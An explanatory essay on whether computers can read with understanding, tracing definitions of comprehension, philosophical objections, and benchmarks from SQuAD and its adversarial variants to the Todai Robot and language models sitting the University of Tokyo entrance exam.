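# Machine reading: can computers combine sources and draw inferences from what they read?

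## What counts as reading with understanding

Machine reading means that a computer takes in ordinary text and can use its content, including conclusions that follow from the text but don't appear in it. The text may be a children's story, a contract or the whole literature of a science. Programs have found documents by matching words since the early 1960s, but finding a book doesn't require knowing what happens in it. Researchers have argued for decades about how to tell whether a machine has understood a text.

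Etzioni, Banko and Cafarella (2006), in *Machine Reading*, proposed the subject as a goal for artificial intelligence and defined it as "the automatic, unsupervised understanding of text". Unsupervised means that nobody writes rules or labels examples for each new kind of fact. Lecture slides that draw on Etzioni's work, *Machine Reading & Open Information Extraction* (2011), turn the definition into a formula:

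R(C) + B → B′

Here C is a collection of texts, R(C) is the result of reading it, B is the set of background beliefs the reader brings to it, and B′ is the set of beliefs the reader ends up with. Most of the difficulty in machine reading turned out to lie in B, which is easy to overlook.

On one slide, Etzioni divided the process into two steps, from text to assertions and from assertions to inferences. By 2010, his group at the University of Washington had made considerable progress on the first step. Its TextRunner program could extract billions of simple facts from web pages, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object, but only from plain sentences. Poon, Christensen and colleagues (2010), in *Machine Reading at the University of Washington*, reported that a slower program, LOFT, gave more than six times as many correct answers as TextRunner to questions about biomedical papers,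 but could not handle nearly as much text. They illustrated the second step with a small example. A reader who learns from one page that kale contains calcium, and from another that calcium helps prevent osteoporosis, can conclude that kale prevents osteoporosis, though that claim appears on neither page.

That is a cross-source inference, a conclusion that follows from two or more texts together but is stated in none of them. As the kale example shows, a conclusion outside mathematics can follow without being certain. Kale might contain too little calcium to matter, or calcium that the body absorbs badly, so a careful reader would want to check the conclusion.

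Combining texts is hard even when they describe the same object. In *A Study of Machine Reading from Multiple Texts*, Peter Clark and John Thompson of Boeing worked through what a program would need to merge four short paragraphs about two-stroke engines from different web pages. One paragraph described the fuel mixture being compressed in the cylinder, and another described the piston compressing it in the combustion chamber. To recognize these as the same event, a reader must know that the combustion chamber is part of the cylinder, which a third paragraph stated. Two of the texts used the word "mixture" for different gases, one fresh and the other burnt, so matching by name would have joined the wrong things. Clark and Thompson merged the paragraphs by hand because they had no program that could do it. Language models have since replaced this kind of hand-built logic, and they can take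 in all four paragraphs as plain text without anyone lining them up first.

### Handling text without comprehending it

Comprehension is the ability to use a text and general knowledge to answer questions whose answers the text does not spell out. A program can do a great deal with text without this ability. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis collected examples in "If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?", a chapter of *Rebooting AI* (2019). One was Google's Talk to Books, a 2018 search tool that encoded each sentence of 100,000 books as a list of numbers and returned the twenty sentences whose numbers were closest to those of the question. When Marcus and Davis asked it who betrayed his teacher for 30 pieces of silver, six of the twenty answers named Judas. The count fell to two when they changed "pieces of silver" to "coins", and to zero when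 they also changed "betrayed" to "sold out", though a person who knows the story would recognize all three as the same question.

A program that answers by copying out a phrase can succeed only where some author has already written the answer down. Marcus and Davis asked Talk to Books, which searches 100,000 books, who the oldest Supreme Court justice was in 1980. Anyone with a list of the justices can work out in a couple of minutes that it was William Brennan, but the tool failed because no sentence in the books contained that answer.

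Marcus and Davis denied that Google Translate comprehended anything, although translation seems to require understanding and by 2019 the program was good enough to amaze even them. They based this on how it had learned, which was by matching words and phrases across enormous numbers of documents that exist in both languages, such as the proceedings of the Canadian parliament. To turn *je mange une pomme* into "I eat an apple", it needed only enough examples of *je* paired with "I" and *pomme* with "apple". It could translate a story one sentence at a time without keeping track of who was in it.

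A program that learns from existing translations can choose the wrong word when the right one depends on the situation. Google Translate turned *Je mange un avocat pour le déjeuner* into "I eat a lawyer for lunch", because *avocat* means both lawyer and avocado, and lawyers come up more often in the parliamentary text it learned from. In another test sentence, an electrician "works on Sundays", and the program chose the French verb for a machine that functions. It made this mistake in August 2018 and translated the sentence correctly in March 2019, but went wrong again when Marcus and Davis removed the full stop or changed the electrician to an engineer.

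So a good translation is weak evidence of comprehension, because most sentences can be translated correctly from correspondences between the languages alone. The few sentences whose translation depends on the situation they describe are a fair test of comprehension, provided that someone varies them. Current systems get the avocado example right, but that alone is as weak a proof as the lawyer example was. The relapse when a full stop was missing was more informative.

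### Kintsch's three levels

Psychologists who study human readers had long distinguished a text's wording and explicit meaning from the situation it describes. Walter Kintsch, working at first with the linguist Teun van Dijk, held that a reader represents a text at three levels. As Graesser and Zwaan describe them, the surface code is the exact wording, which readers mostly keep only for the clause they are reading. The textbase is the meaning of the explicit statements without their wording, plus the few inferences needed to connect them. The situation model represents the people, places and events that the text is about. Gernsbacher quotes the 1983 formulation, in which the model covers "the events, actions, persons, and in general the situation, a text is about".

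AURA Lab's *Model of text comprehension* gives a two-sentence example: "The thief fled. The police gave chase." A reader soon forgets the wording but remembers that someone fled and someone gave chase. She also infers from what she knows about crime that the police were chasing the thief, and that they did so because of the theft, though neither point is in the text.

According to Zwaan and Radvansky (1998), many researchers had come to equate comprehending a text with building a coherent situation model. *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading*, a later paper on school tests, notes that a textbase is enough for shallow comprehension, so two tests labeled "comprehension" may measure different abilities. This applies equally to machines. For example, asking what the thief did tests the textbase, while asking why the police ran tests the situation model.

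Kintsch's theory is about human minds and doesn't imply that a machine must build the same three layers. But it can be used to sort questions into two kinds, those that can be answered from the sentences alone and those that require the reader to work out what was going on.

### Was Ella Fitzgerald alive in 1960?

Marcus and Davis used a few lines from the *New York Times* of 25 April 2017 to show how quickly ordinary prose raises questions about the situation it describes. That day would have been Ella Fitzgerald's 100th birthday. Loren Schoenberg, a New Yorker, had played saxophone alongside the "First Lady of Song" in 1990, when her career was almost over, and he likened her to a vintage bottle of wine. A reader can find Schoenberg's instrument in the text, but must do more to answer the five questions below.

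| Question | What the passage contains | What the reader supplies | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Fitzgerald alive in 1990? | She was near the end of her career that year | People are alive during their careers | Yes |
| Was she alive in 1960? | The date of her 100th birthday | The subtraction that puts her birth in 1917; the fact that she was alive in 1990; the rule that a person is alive at every moment between birth and death | Yes |
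| Was she alive in 1860? | The same date | Nobody is alive before birth | No |
| Did Schoenberg ever meet her? | He played alongside the "First Lady of Song" | The title refers to Fitzgerald, though the passage never quite makes that explicit; playing music with someone generally involves meeting them | Yes |
| Does he think she was an alcoholic drink? | He compared her to a bottle of wine | What people have in mind when they make comparisons; people cannot turn into drinks | No |

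The knowledge that readers supply is all ordinary. Writers leave it out because every reader has it. It was hard to collect for a machine because nobody had written most of it down as a list of facts. A machine that has the right facts can still misinterpret a question. WolframAlpha, a question-answering service with large built-in databases, held the dates of Fitzgerald's birth and death. When Marcus and Davis asked it whether she was alive in 1960, it treated the question as "Is she alive now?" and answered no.

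Their other main example also involves motives. In *Farmer Boy*, a children's book by Laura Ingalls Wilder, nine-year-old Almanzo finds a wallet and asks a Mr. Thompson whether he has lost one. Thompson jumps and slaps a hand to his pocket. He had assumed his wallet was there, but the question made him doubt it, so he checked. To follow this, a reader must know that people can drop things without noticing, that they carry wallets in their pockets and care about the money inside, that they hurry to check when they doubt something important to them, and that a hand on the outside of a pocket can feel whether it is full. The reader must also apply this knowledge differently as circumstances change. Thompson would not have jumped if Almanzo had found someone else's grandmother's wallet, and if a mugger had just taken his wallet at knifepoint, it would be odd for him not to know it was gone.

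On 16 November 2018 the two men gave the story to the leading model on the website of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, with four questions much easier than that one. The model correctly gave the sum in the wallet and the owner's name. But when asked what was in the wallet, it answered "counted the money", and when asked who had found the wallet, it named Thompson.

Chat systems have routinely answered questions of this sort since about 2023, so the examples no longer show the limits of what machines can do. They are also much less useful as tests, because the book gives the reasoning behind the answers along with the questions. A model trained on the book, or on any of the many pages that discuss it, might repeat that reasoning instead of working it out.

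### The yardstick of 2019 and the prediction of 2017

Marcus and Davis treated understanding a children's story as the minimum requirement. The finished machine reader they described would answer essentially any reasonable question about what it had read. It would also synthesize information from several documents, whereas earlier programs had underlined a passage and returned it. They had in mind answers such as a list of the seven Horcruxes in the Harry Potter books, which no single passage gives, a lawyer's account of a line of precedents, or a theory that explains observations scattered over many papers.

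This standard has no pass mark. Human readers also get reasonable questions wrong, and "essentially any" doesn't specify how many failures a machine may have or of what kind. The standard does distinguish between abilities that a program may not have together. A program might handle any single page well but miss what two pages jointly imply, or combine two pages correctly but lose count over two hundred. In 2019 Marcus and Davis wrote that computers were "still functionally illiterate" and considered even the entry requirement a fairly distant prospect.

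Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, agreed that machines did not yet read with understanding but expected that to change. In his TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) cited an earlier speaker on the current limits, Noriko Arai, who led a Japanese project to pass the University of Tokyo's entrance examination by machine. He said that very soon after machines could read with understanding, they "will have read everything that the human race has ever written". With that much information, and the ability to look further ahead that programs had already shown in the board game Go, he expected them to make better real-world decisions than people do. In an interview for *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018), he set a low threshold, saying that a machine with general intelligence would shoot past anything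 a human being has ever done once it got beyond a kindergarten reading level.

The prediction is based on reading speed. People read slowly and have limited lifetimes, so no one can read more than a small fraction of what others have written. On this view, a machine's only handicap is that it does not understand what it reads, and once it does, how much it can read depends only on running time. Marcus and Davis had similar hopes for medicine, where they put the number of new papers at seven thousand a day.

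The two steps happened in the opposite order. Developers first ran a large part of the public web through language models, and people argued afterwards about whether the models understood any of it. Russell's sentence is now harder to judge than it looked in 2017, because "have read everything" can mean either that the text passed through a machine once or that the machine can use all of it when somebody asks. The decisions he had in mind require reading in the second, stronger sense.

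### Defining comprehension before testing it

Researchers usually used reading tests to judge whether a machine understood what it read, but a group at the company Elemental Cognition thought the tests of the day could not show this. In *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) objected to the habit of looking for ever harder questions. They compared it to training for a sprint by trying whatever gym exercises look strenuous, which works some of the right muscles, without first asking which muscles a sprinter needs.

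They criticized each source of test questions in turn. People who invent questions about a passage ask about what interests them and skip what seems obvious. School examinations also skip the obvious, since pupils can be trusted to know it. Queries collected from search engines cover only a fraction of each document. They also faulted questions that need several facts in sequence, because they thought an application depends on which facts a system can get out of a text, however many steps of inference each one takes.

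They proposed first writing down what a reader of a given kind of text must know afterwards. For stories, they took four groups of questions from research on human readers: where everyone and everything is over time, what happens and in what order, how events cause other events, and why the characters act as they do. An annotator fills in this set of questions, called a template of understanding, for a particular story, in plain English and including what seems obvious. In one of their fragments, it is raining, and the dog Rover runs out of the door, barks when he feels the rain and runs straight back in. Answering a "why" question requires a contrast, so the annotator explains why Rover went in rather than staying where he was: he was getting rained on outside, he would not be rained on inside, and most dogs would rather not be rained on.

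To see how the systems of 2020 would do, researchers wrote 201 multiple-choice questions about two stories from an existing school-test collection and gave them to XLNet, a strong model of the time. They asked for each piece of information in at least two ways. In one story, a man gets Mr. Green to drive him home by pretending to guide Mr. Green to a hotel. One question asked what happened on the drive (they came to a small house), and another asked how the man's directions had turned out (they led to where the man wanted to go).

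| | XLNet | Two human readers, average | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions answered correctly | 37% | 96% | 15% |
| Groups with every version answered correctly | 20% | 93% | 4% |

The second row is more informative. Rewording lowered people's score by three points and XLNet's by seventeen, nearly half its original score, so many of XLNet's right answers must have depended on the wording or on luck. The same model scored almost 82% on the collection's own questions. Elemental Cognition reported only the 20% figure when it presented the work to the public.

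The pilot was small, with two stories and one model, and its writers built the wrong answers partly from words that appeared in the story near words from the question, which can mislead any program that matches words. XLNet is long obsolete, and its score does not show how well the systems of 2026 would do. The complaint about method still holds, because a high score on questions that somebody thought difficult does not show what a system would get wrong on questions nobody thought worth asking. The template is also only a minimum standard, as Dunietz and colleagues pointed out themselves. It does not cover a story's message or its likeness to other stories, and it is limited to a single text, so a machine could satisfy it completely and still fall far short of what Marcus and Davis wanted.

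### What a language model is, and three ways it can have read something

Nearly all current machine-reading systems are language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, that developers train to predict how a text continues. It processes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. During training, the model predicts the next token in a text, and the training program then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual next token more probable. This happens over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, until it responds to questions instead of merely continuing them.

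These numbers normally stay the same when someone uses the finished model. The model works from its context window, the text available to it while it answers: the question, the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. Developers state the window's size limit in tokens.

A model can have "read" a text in three different senses. It may have met the text in training, in which case it keeps no copy to look up, only the changes that training made to its numerical parameters. Those changes may be large for a famous passage that thousands of pages repeat and close to nothing for a remark that appeared once. The model generally cannot tell where it learned a particular fact. Alternatively, the full text may be in the context window, where the model can quote it and refer back to it until the conversation ends, provided the text fits. Finally, the model may rely on retrieval, in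 which a search program looks through a collection too large for the window and places the passages it finds there. The model then has the exact words of a few passages and nothing from the rest of the collection, so it cannot make up for a search that misses the relevant page, however well it reads.

The Fitzgerald example shows why the difference matters when testing a model. A model that is given the *New York Times* lines and answers that she was alive in 1960 may have done the subtraction and applied the rule about birth and death. It may equally have used her dates from its training data, where they appear many times, without using the passage. A tester can distinguish the two by inventing a singer, or by moving the birthday to another year and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. Dunietz and colleagues recommended fiction for the same reason, since a system cannot look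 up what happens in an unpublished story.

In 2010, Poon and colleagues called for a system that would learn continuously, adding each new document to what it knew. Language models fit this requirement poorly because their training stops at some date, and anything written later has to be supplied through the context window.

### The dispute over the word "understanding"

Some philosophers and linguists would say that everything so far has missed the question, since a machine could pass any test and still understand nothing. The best-known argument for this view, in John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), was originally about machine reading. Searle discussed programs that Roger Schank and his students wrote at Yale in the 1970s, which answered questions about short stories set in restaurants by using stored "scripts" of what normally happens there. He imagined a man who knows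 no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass him stories and questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to match the characters by shape and pass other characters back. The rules are so good that his answers look like those of a native speaker. Searle argued that the man still understands no Chinese, and that a computer running a program does no more than he does.

The most common reply is that the man is only part of a system that includes the rulebook, and that any understanding belongs to the whole system. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook and do the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still would not know that a given character meant "hamburger".

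Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a language model trained only on form has no way to learn meaning, which they defined as the relation between the form of an expression and what a speaker wants to communicate with it. They illustrated this with a story in which two people on separate islands talk by telegraph and a clever octopus taps the cable. The octopus learns the patterns of their messages so well that it can cut the line and pass for one of them. The other person is then attacked by a bear and asks how to fight it off with some sticks. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail here because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

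Those who disagree tend to start from how people use the word. A teacher decides that a pupil has understood a chapter when the pupil can explain it, draw the right conclusions from it and apply it to a new case, and the teacher does this without examining what happens inside the pupil's head. On this view, people use "understand" to describe reliable inference, and there is no good reason to apply a stricter standard to machines. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill gave this position a theoretical basis in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They argued that much of a word's meaning lies in its connections with other words and concepts, and that a model can acquire those connections from text.

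The comparison with the pupil has a weakness, which Dunietz and colleagues noticed in their discussion of multiple choice. When a person does well in a test, the examiner can assume a good deal about what that person must have known, because people resemble one another. A program may have found the answer through some incidental feature of the wording. Testing can address this objection. An examiner can reword the question, change a fact in the passage, or use a text written after training ended, and then count how often the answers stay right. If they stay right throughout, it becomes less likely that the program is relying on such a feature. Bender and Koller's octopus story can also be tested, insofar as it predicts failure on requests unlike anything in the training text. Language models now give sensible advice about bears, but Bender and Koller could answer that the web is full of such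 advice, and that many current models train on images as well as text and so no longer learn from form alone.

Experiments can also reveal something about what happens inside a model. Marcus and Davis thought that deep learning could not build a model of the situation in a story, and that one could not even ask such a system what Thompson would have done had he felt the expected bulge in his pocket. Anyone can now ask a chat system that question and get a reasonable reply. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues went further by examining a model's internal activity. They trained a small language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found that they could read the state of the board from that activity. When they altered the activity to correspond to a different position, the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal in that position.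 Othello is much simpler than the world of a story like *Farmer Boy*, but the experiment shows that training on sequences of symbols can produce a representation of what the symbols describe.

None of this refutes Searle's argument, because he assumed from the start that the machine would answer perfectly. No test score could count against him, and he would regard a map of the board inside the network as more symbols that the man in the room shuffles without knowing what they stand for. Whether he is right matters a great deal for what machines are, but it doesn't affect whether, or how often, a machine that has read two papers on kale and calcium will draw the right conclusion from them.

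## One passage at a time: SQuAD and the Todai Robot

Most reading tests of the 2010s gave a machine one short passage and asked questions about it. The best known is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). It has 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, and each answer is a phrase that appears word for word in the paragraph.

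The questions came from crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. Each worker had about four minutes to write up to five questions on a paragraph and highlight the shortest phrase that answered each one. The instructions encouraged workers to ask hard questions in their own words, and the web page blocked copying and pasting. One paragraph explained that precipitation "falls under gravity", and a worker asked what causes precipitation to fall. To answer "gravity", a reader has to understand that "under" introduces a cause here, not a place.

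Rajpurkar and colleagues examined a sample of 192 SQuAD questions. Almost two thirds rearranged the grammar of the sentence containing the answer, and a third replaced a word with a synonym. Only 13.6% required the reader to combine sentences. SQuAD therefore mainly tests what Kintsch called the textbase, the explicit content of the passage, and seldom requires a model of the situation the passage describes.

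### Exact match and F1

A program marks the answers in two ways, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the" in both. Exact match gives a point for an answer identical to one in the key and nothing for any other. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision (P), the share of the answer's words that are in the key, with recall (R), the share of the key's words that are in the answer:

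F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the key is "Paris" and a system answers "city of Paris". The system gets no point for exact match. One of the answer's three words is in the key, so P is 1/3, and the answer includes the key's only word, so R is 1. F1 is then (2 × 1/3 × 1) / (4/3), or 0.5. If the key lists several acceptable answers, the program uses the one that gives the highest score, then averages the scores over all questions.

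To get a human score, Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least two more answers to each test question from other crowd workers. They treated the second answer as the human attempt and the others as the answer key. People scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, and most of their misses were disagreements about where a phrase should begin or end. Someone who wrote "movement of the monsoon trough" where the key had "monsoon trough" scored zero on exact match and two thirds on F1, though both people had clearly understood the paragraph. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives the higher human figures used in later comparisons, 82.304% and 91.221%.

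The first program that Rajpurkar and colleagues built for the test reached an F1 of 51.0%. It found the right sentence 79.3% of the time but often chose the wrong words within it. It also did worse as the question's grammar differed more from the sentence's, while people did equally well regardless.

### "Computer AI can now read better than you do"

The best exact-match score on SQuAD rose from just over 70% at the end of 2016 to 82.1% a year later, according to Gradient Flow's *An intuitive overview of recent advances in automated reading comprehension, Part I*. In January 2018 a system from Alibaba scored 82.440% and one from Microsoft 82.650%, both above the human score of 82.304%. Alibaba's news site, Alizila, announced the company's result as a first in *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*. Press headlines made broader claims, including Bloomberg's *Computer AI Can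 Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) and one found by The Verge, "Robots can now read better than humans, putting millions of jobs at risk".

Alibaba's lead over people was 0.136 percentage points. The scores came from about ten thousand questions that Stanford had held back, so the lead amounts to roughly a dozen answers. Bloomberg described a quiz of more than 100,000 questions, but most of those were for training. Both systems were still more than two points behind people on F1, which gives partial credit for answers with a few extra words.

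The human score was a poor measure of how well people read. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) calculated that the crowd workers had about 24 seconds for each answer and earned six cents for it. It also found a question about the home of the Scottish Parliament that one worker answered with "Edinburgh" and two with "Scottish Parliament building". The disagreement lowered the human score, though all three had read the paragraph correctly. Yoav Goldberg, a language researcher at Bar-Ilan University, told The Verge that the human answers were meant to check the quality of the dataset, not people's abilities.

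Percy Liang, one of the test's designers, told The Verge that when such a program is asked when someone was born, it detects the word "when" and searches the passage for dates. Gary Marcus similarly argued on Twitter, The Next Web reported, that the test showed machines could highlight relevant passages but didn't prove they understood them. Pranav Rajpurkar still saw some value in the result, because before SQuAD nobody could have said for sure that computers would ever match people on factual questions about Wikipedia. Alibaba was already using the technology to help answer customers' enquiries.

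### Adding a sentence to the passage

Half a year before the headlines, Liang and his student Robin Jia published evidence that high SQuAD scores did not require much understanding. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), they added one sentence to the end of a paragraph. The sentence resembled the question but did not answer it, so the correct answer stayed the same.

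They generated most of each sentence automatically. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", a program changed "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign". It then picked a fake answer of roughly the right grammatical type, "Central Park", and combined it with the altered question to make a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers corrected the grammar, and other workers removed any sentence that contradicted the real answer.

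Jia and Liang tried this on sixteen published systems with a thousand questions. In the main version, they tested up to five such sentences against each system and kept the one that hurt its performance most. In a milder version, they added one of the sentences at random.

| Average F1 | Original paragraph | Most damaging sentence added | Random sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen systems | 75.4 | 36.4 | 46.6 |
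| People | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 |

The last column gives the fairer comparison, because people make occasional slips and choosing the worst of five results picks out those slips. With one random sentence, people lost 3.4 points and the systems lost almost 29. (The systems' average in that column comes from the sixteen scores that Jia and Liang published.)

In a study of four of the systems, the wrong answer came from the added sentence in 96.6% of the failures. One paragraph stated that the quarterback John Elway had won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38. A system that had correctly named Elway changed its answer to Jeff Dean after Jia and Liang added a sentence about Dean's jersey number in an invented Champ Bowl XXXIV. The systems were also fooled less often when the question shared an exact run of words with the original paragraph, as one would expect of programs that look for the sentence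 most like the question.

Training on such examples did not solve the problem. Jia and Liang retrained one system on paragraphs with added sentences, and its score on such paragraphs rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the added sentence to the beginning of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained system scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject a few specific names.

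The experiment shows that a system could get most SQuAD questions right while being unable to tell an answer from a sentence with similar words. The sixteen systems did not include the two that made the news in 2018, so we can't tell from this experiment how they would have done.

Those systems also had no way to signal that a paragraph lacked the answer. "It'll always spit you back something," Stephen Merity of Salesforce said in a news report that Valley News carried. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) responded in *Know What You Don't Know* with a second version of the test. It added more than 50,000 questions that had no answer in the paragraph but were written to look as if they did. A strong system that had scored 86% F1 on the first version scored 66% on the second. By the end of 2019, the best systems had passed the human score on both versions.

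### Taking the passage away

A system might also get a question right without using the passage at all. Such a shortcut, which avoids the reading that the test was meant to require, is easy to check for, but few designers of reading tests had reported doing so. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, checked five popular tests. They trained systems on questions whose passages they had replaced with gibberish containing the possible answers, and on passages paired with random questions.

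SQuAD did well on this test. A leading system scored 79.1% F1 with both the passage and the question, 14.8% with only the passage and 4.0% with only the question. The format is part of the reason, since a system that must copy a phrase from a paragraph can do little when the paragraph is nonsense. The systems did depend on the passage, but Jia and Liang had shown that they often used it by matching words.

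On several other tests that published papers had used to measure reading, systems often answered correctly even when the passage or the question was withheld. In the Children's Book Test, a system reads twenty sentences of a story and fills in the word missing from the twenty-first. One system chose the missing verb correctly 55.7% of the time without the story and 52.5% of the time with it. Who-did-What asks for a person's name missing from a news story, and a system found the right name 52.2% of the time without seeing the real question and 67.0% of the time with it. On one of the twenty exercises in bAbI, which are built from sentence templates, a system scored 91% from the questions alone and 93% with the passages too.

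### The Todai Robot

The Todai Robot project tested programs on an exam written for people, unlike Stanford's test, whose questions were written for machines. Noriko Arai, a mathematician at the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo, started the project in 2011. She aimed to get a program through the entrance exam of the University of Tokyo, known in Japan as Todai, by 2021. Candidates first sit a national multiple-choice exam, and those who do well enough go on to the university's own written papers.

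The "robot" was several programs. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019), a paper on a similar American effort, lists separate systems for maths, physics, English and history. It adds that researchers sometimes modified or annotated the questions before giving them to the programs. For maths, a program translated each problem into logical formulas, which other software then solved. For history, a program searched textbooks and Wikipedia for statements that agreed or disagreed with the answer options. It wrote essays by selecting sentences from those sources and joining them together.

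This worked better than many people expected. On a mock version of the national exam in 2016, the robot scored 525 out of 950, compared with about 438 for the average candidate. Arai said in her 2017 TED talk that this put it among the top 20% of candidates. The score would have been enough for most of Japan's universities. The maths program also did very well on a mock version of Todai's own paper. But candidates for Todai generally need more than 80% on the national exam, and the robot had 55%.

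Language papers held the robot back. One English question left out a remark from a conversation between two friends walking to a bookstore. The first friend says "Wait" and then makes the missing remark. The second thanks him, says this always happens, and promises to tie his shoe more carefully this time. The missing remark is that the second friend's shoelace is undone. The robot got the question wrong, although the conversation is short and its words are simple. To find the answer, a reader has to picture two people on a street and ask why one of them would stop. Arai's team ended its attempt on Todai in 2016, and *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* gives as one reason the difficulty of building a machine that could "grasp meaning in a broad spectrum".

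Arai concluded that neither her robot nor any other program of the time could read. She wondered why 80% of candidates, who could presumably read, had still done worse than the robot. She suspected that many of them couldn't read as well as their teachers assumed, so she built a test of short passages from school textbooks and gave it to thousands of pupils.

In a book published in Japan in 2018, Arai described a test question that gave pupils a short passage to read. It said that Alex is a name for both men and women, short for the woman's name Alexandra and the man's name Alexander. Pupils had to complete the sentence "Alexandra's short name is ...", choosing from Alex, Alexander, man and woman. Only 38% of the junior high school pupils and 65% of the high school pupils chose Alex. Arai thought that many pupils picked out familiar words and guessed, much as her robot did, and that schools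 should teach them to read before worrying about teaching them to code.

Arai's finding makes outscoring people weaker evidence that a machine can read. If many people pass exams by matching words and remembering facts, a machine can beat them by doing the same thing faster. However, low marks on a test with nothing at stake may partly reflect boredom, just as the SQuAD workers may not have done their best for six cents.

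### Language models sit the same exam

LifePrompt, a Tokyo AI company, has given the University of Tokyo's entrance exam to general-purpose language models every year since 2024. In 2024, GPT-4 failed to reach the pass mark for any of the university's courses. OpenAI's o1, which was trained to write out its reasoning before answering, was the first to pass, in 2025, as 황 (2026) reported in *2년 전엔 탈락했는데…챗GPT, 도쿄대 입시 ‘수석 합격’ 점수 받아*, an article in the South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo. In 2026, two of the three models LifePrompt tested beat every human candidate.

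| Score out of 550, 2026 | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking (OpenAI) | 503.59 | 452 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (Google) | 496.54 | about 460 |
| Best human candidate | 453.60 | 434 |

The third model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored below the best human but beat the lowest passing score by more than 100 points in every course. The Gemini humanities figure comes from VietNamNet's *ChatGPT vượt điểm thí sinh thật trong kỳ thi đầu vào*, and the others come from 황. The totals combine the national exam with the university's own exam papers.

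The conditions were stricter than for the Todai Robot. Nobody annotated the questions, and each model handled every subject. LifePrompt gave the models images of the exam pages and did not let them search the web. Teachers from Kawaijuku, a large chain of exam-preparation schools, marked the written answers by the standards they use for real candidates. Outside marking matters because LifePrompt works in the AI business and chose what to publish. Academic Jobs' *AI Breakthrough* reports a separate test by a rival chain, Toshin, in which three models scored above 80% on the university's own papers.

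The models could not have been trained on the 2026 questions, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released all three by the previous December and the university held its exam in late February. The models had very probably been trained on earlier papers, which Japanese publishers print every year with sample answers. This is hardly an unfair advantage, since human candidates practise on the same papers, but the type of question would have been familiar.

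Much of the improvement had little to do with reading. On the science-track maths paper, ChatGPT went from 38 points out of 120 in 2025 to full marks in 2026. The subjects that depend more on text also improved, but by less. On the national exam, ChatGPT's score in the subjects for one humanities course rose from 66% in 2024 to 91% in 2025 and 97% in 2026, according to bne IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan’s university entrance exams*. Its weakest subject there in 2026 was Japanese, at 90%, according to Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects*. That is still far better than anything the Todai Robot achieved with language.

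The clear exception was the world history paper, which requires long written answers. GPT-5.2 scored 15 points out of 60 on it, according to UDN's *ChatGPT解東京、京都大學考題 分數超越真人榜首*. LifePrompt and the markers attributed the low marks on essay questions to trouble selecting information, organizing an answer and working out what the examiner wanted. The model evidently knew a great deal of history, but the markers' description suggests that it had trouble deciding which facts answered the question. Clumsy writing can also lower an essay mark, so the score doesn't show exactly how much of the fault lay in reading the question.

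### What a single passage can still test

SQuAD scores no longer distinguish good systems from better ones. The best exact-match score had reached 89.9% by the end of 2019, according to Gradient Flow. Rajpurkar and colleagues had judged that about 6% of the questions they sampled were ambiguous or had a wrong answer in the key, so flaws in the test caused part of the remaining shortfall.

Harder passages do not necessarily lead to harder questions. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022) collected questions on passages from seven kinds of source. They found that a passage's source, length and readability made no significant difference to how hard the questions were.

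Kaushik and Lipton's favourable verdict on SQuAD also no longer holds. The system they tested had learned its task from SQuAD alone, so without the passage it had almost no information to draw on. A current language model has been trained on most of Wikipedia and can answer when Martin Luther died without the passage. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (2023) calls this "zero comprehension", meaning that a candidate can answer from general knowledge without reading the text. A question that required reading in 2018 may not require it now, so testers have to repeat the check for each new model.

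Single passages are still useful for controlled changes, since a tester can know everything in them. Besides moving a date, as in the Fitzgerald example, a tester can remove the sentence that contains the answer and check whether the model responds that the answer is missing. Irrelevant additions can also still cause errors. Rajeev and colleagues reported in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025) that adding a remark about how much cats sleep to a maths problem more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer from the reasoning models they attacked.

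A model that fails such a test has a definite weakness, but passing shows only that it can use one short text reliably. The test doesn't measure whether the model would connect a page about the calcium in kale with another about calcium and osteoporosis.

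## Questions that need several documents: HotpotQA and MuSiQue

Researchers test whether a program can connect texts by asking it multi-hop questions, which need several facts in sequence. Each step is a hop. "When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" is a two-hop question. A reader must first learn from an article about the band that its singer and songwriter is Thom Yorke, then find his date of birth in another article. Yorke links the two articles, though the question never mentions him. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) used this example in *HotpotQA* and called such a link a "bridge entity".

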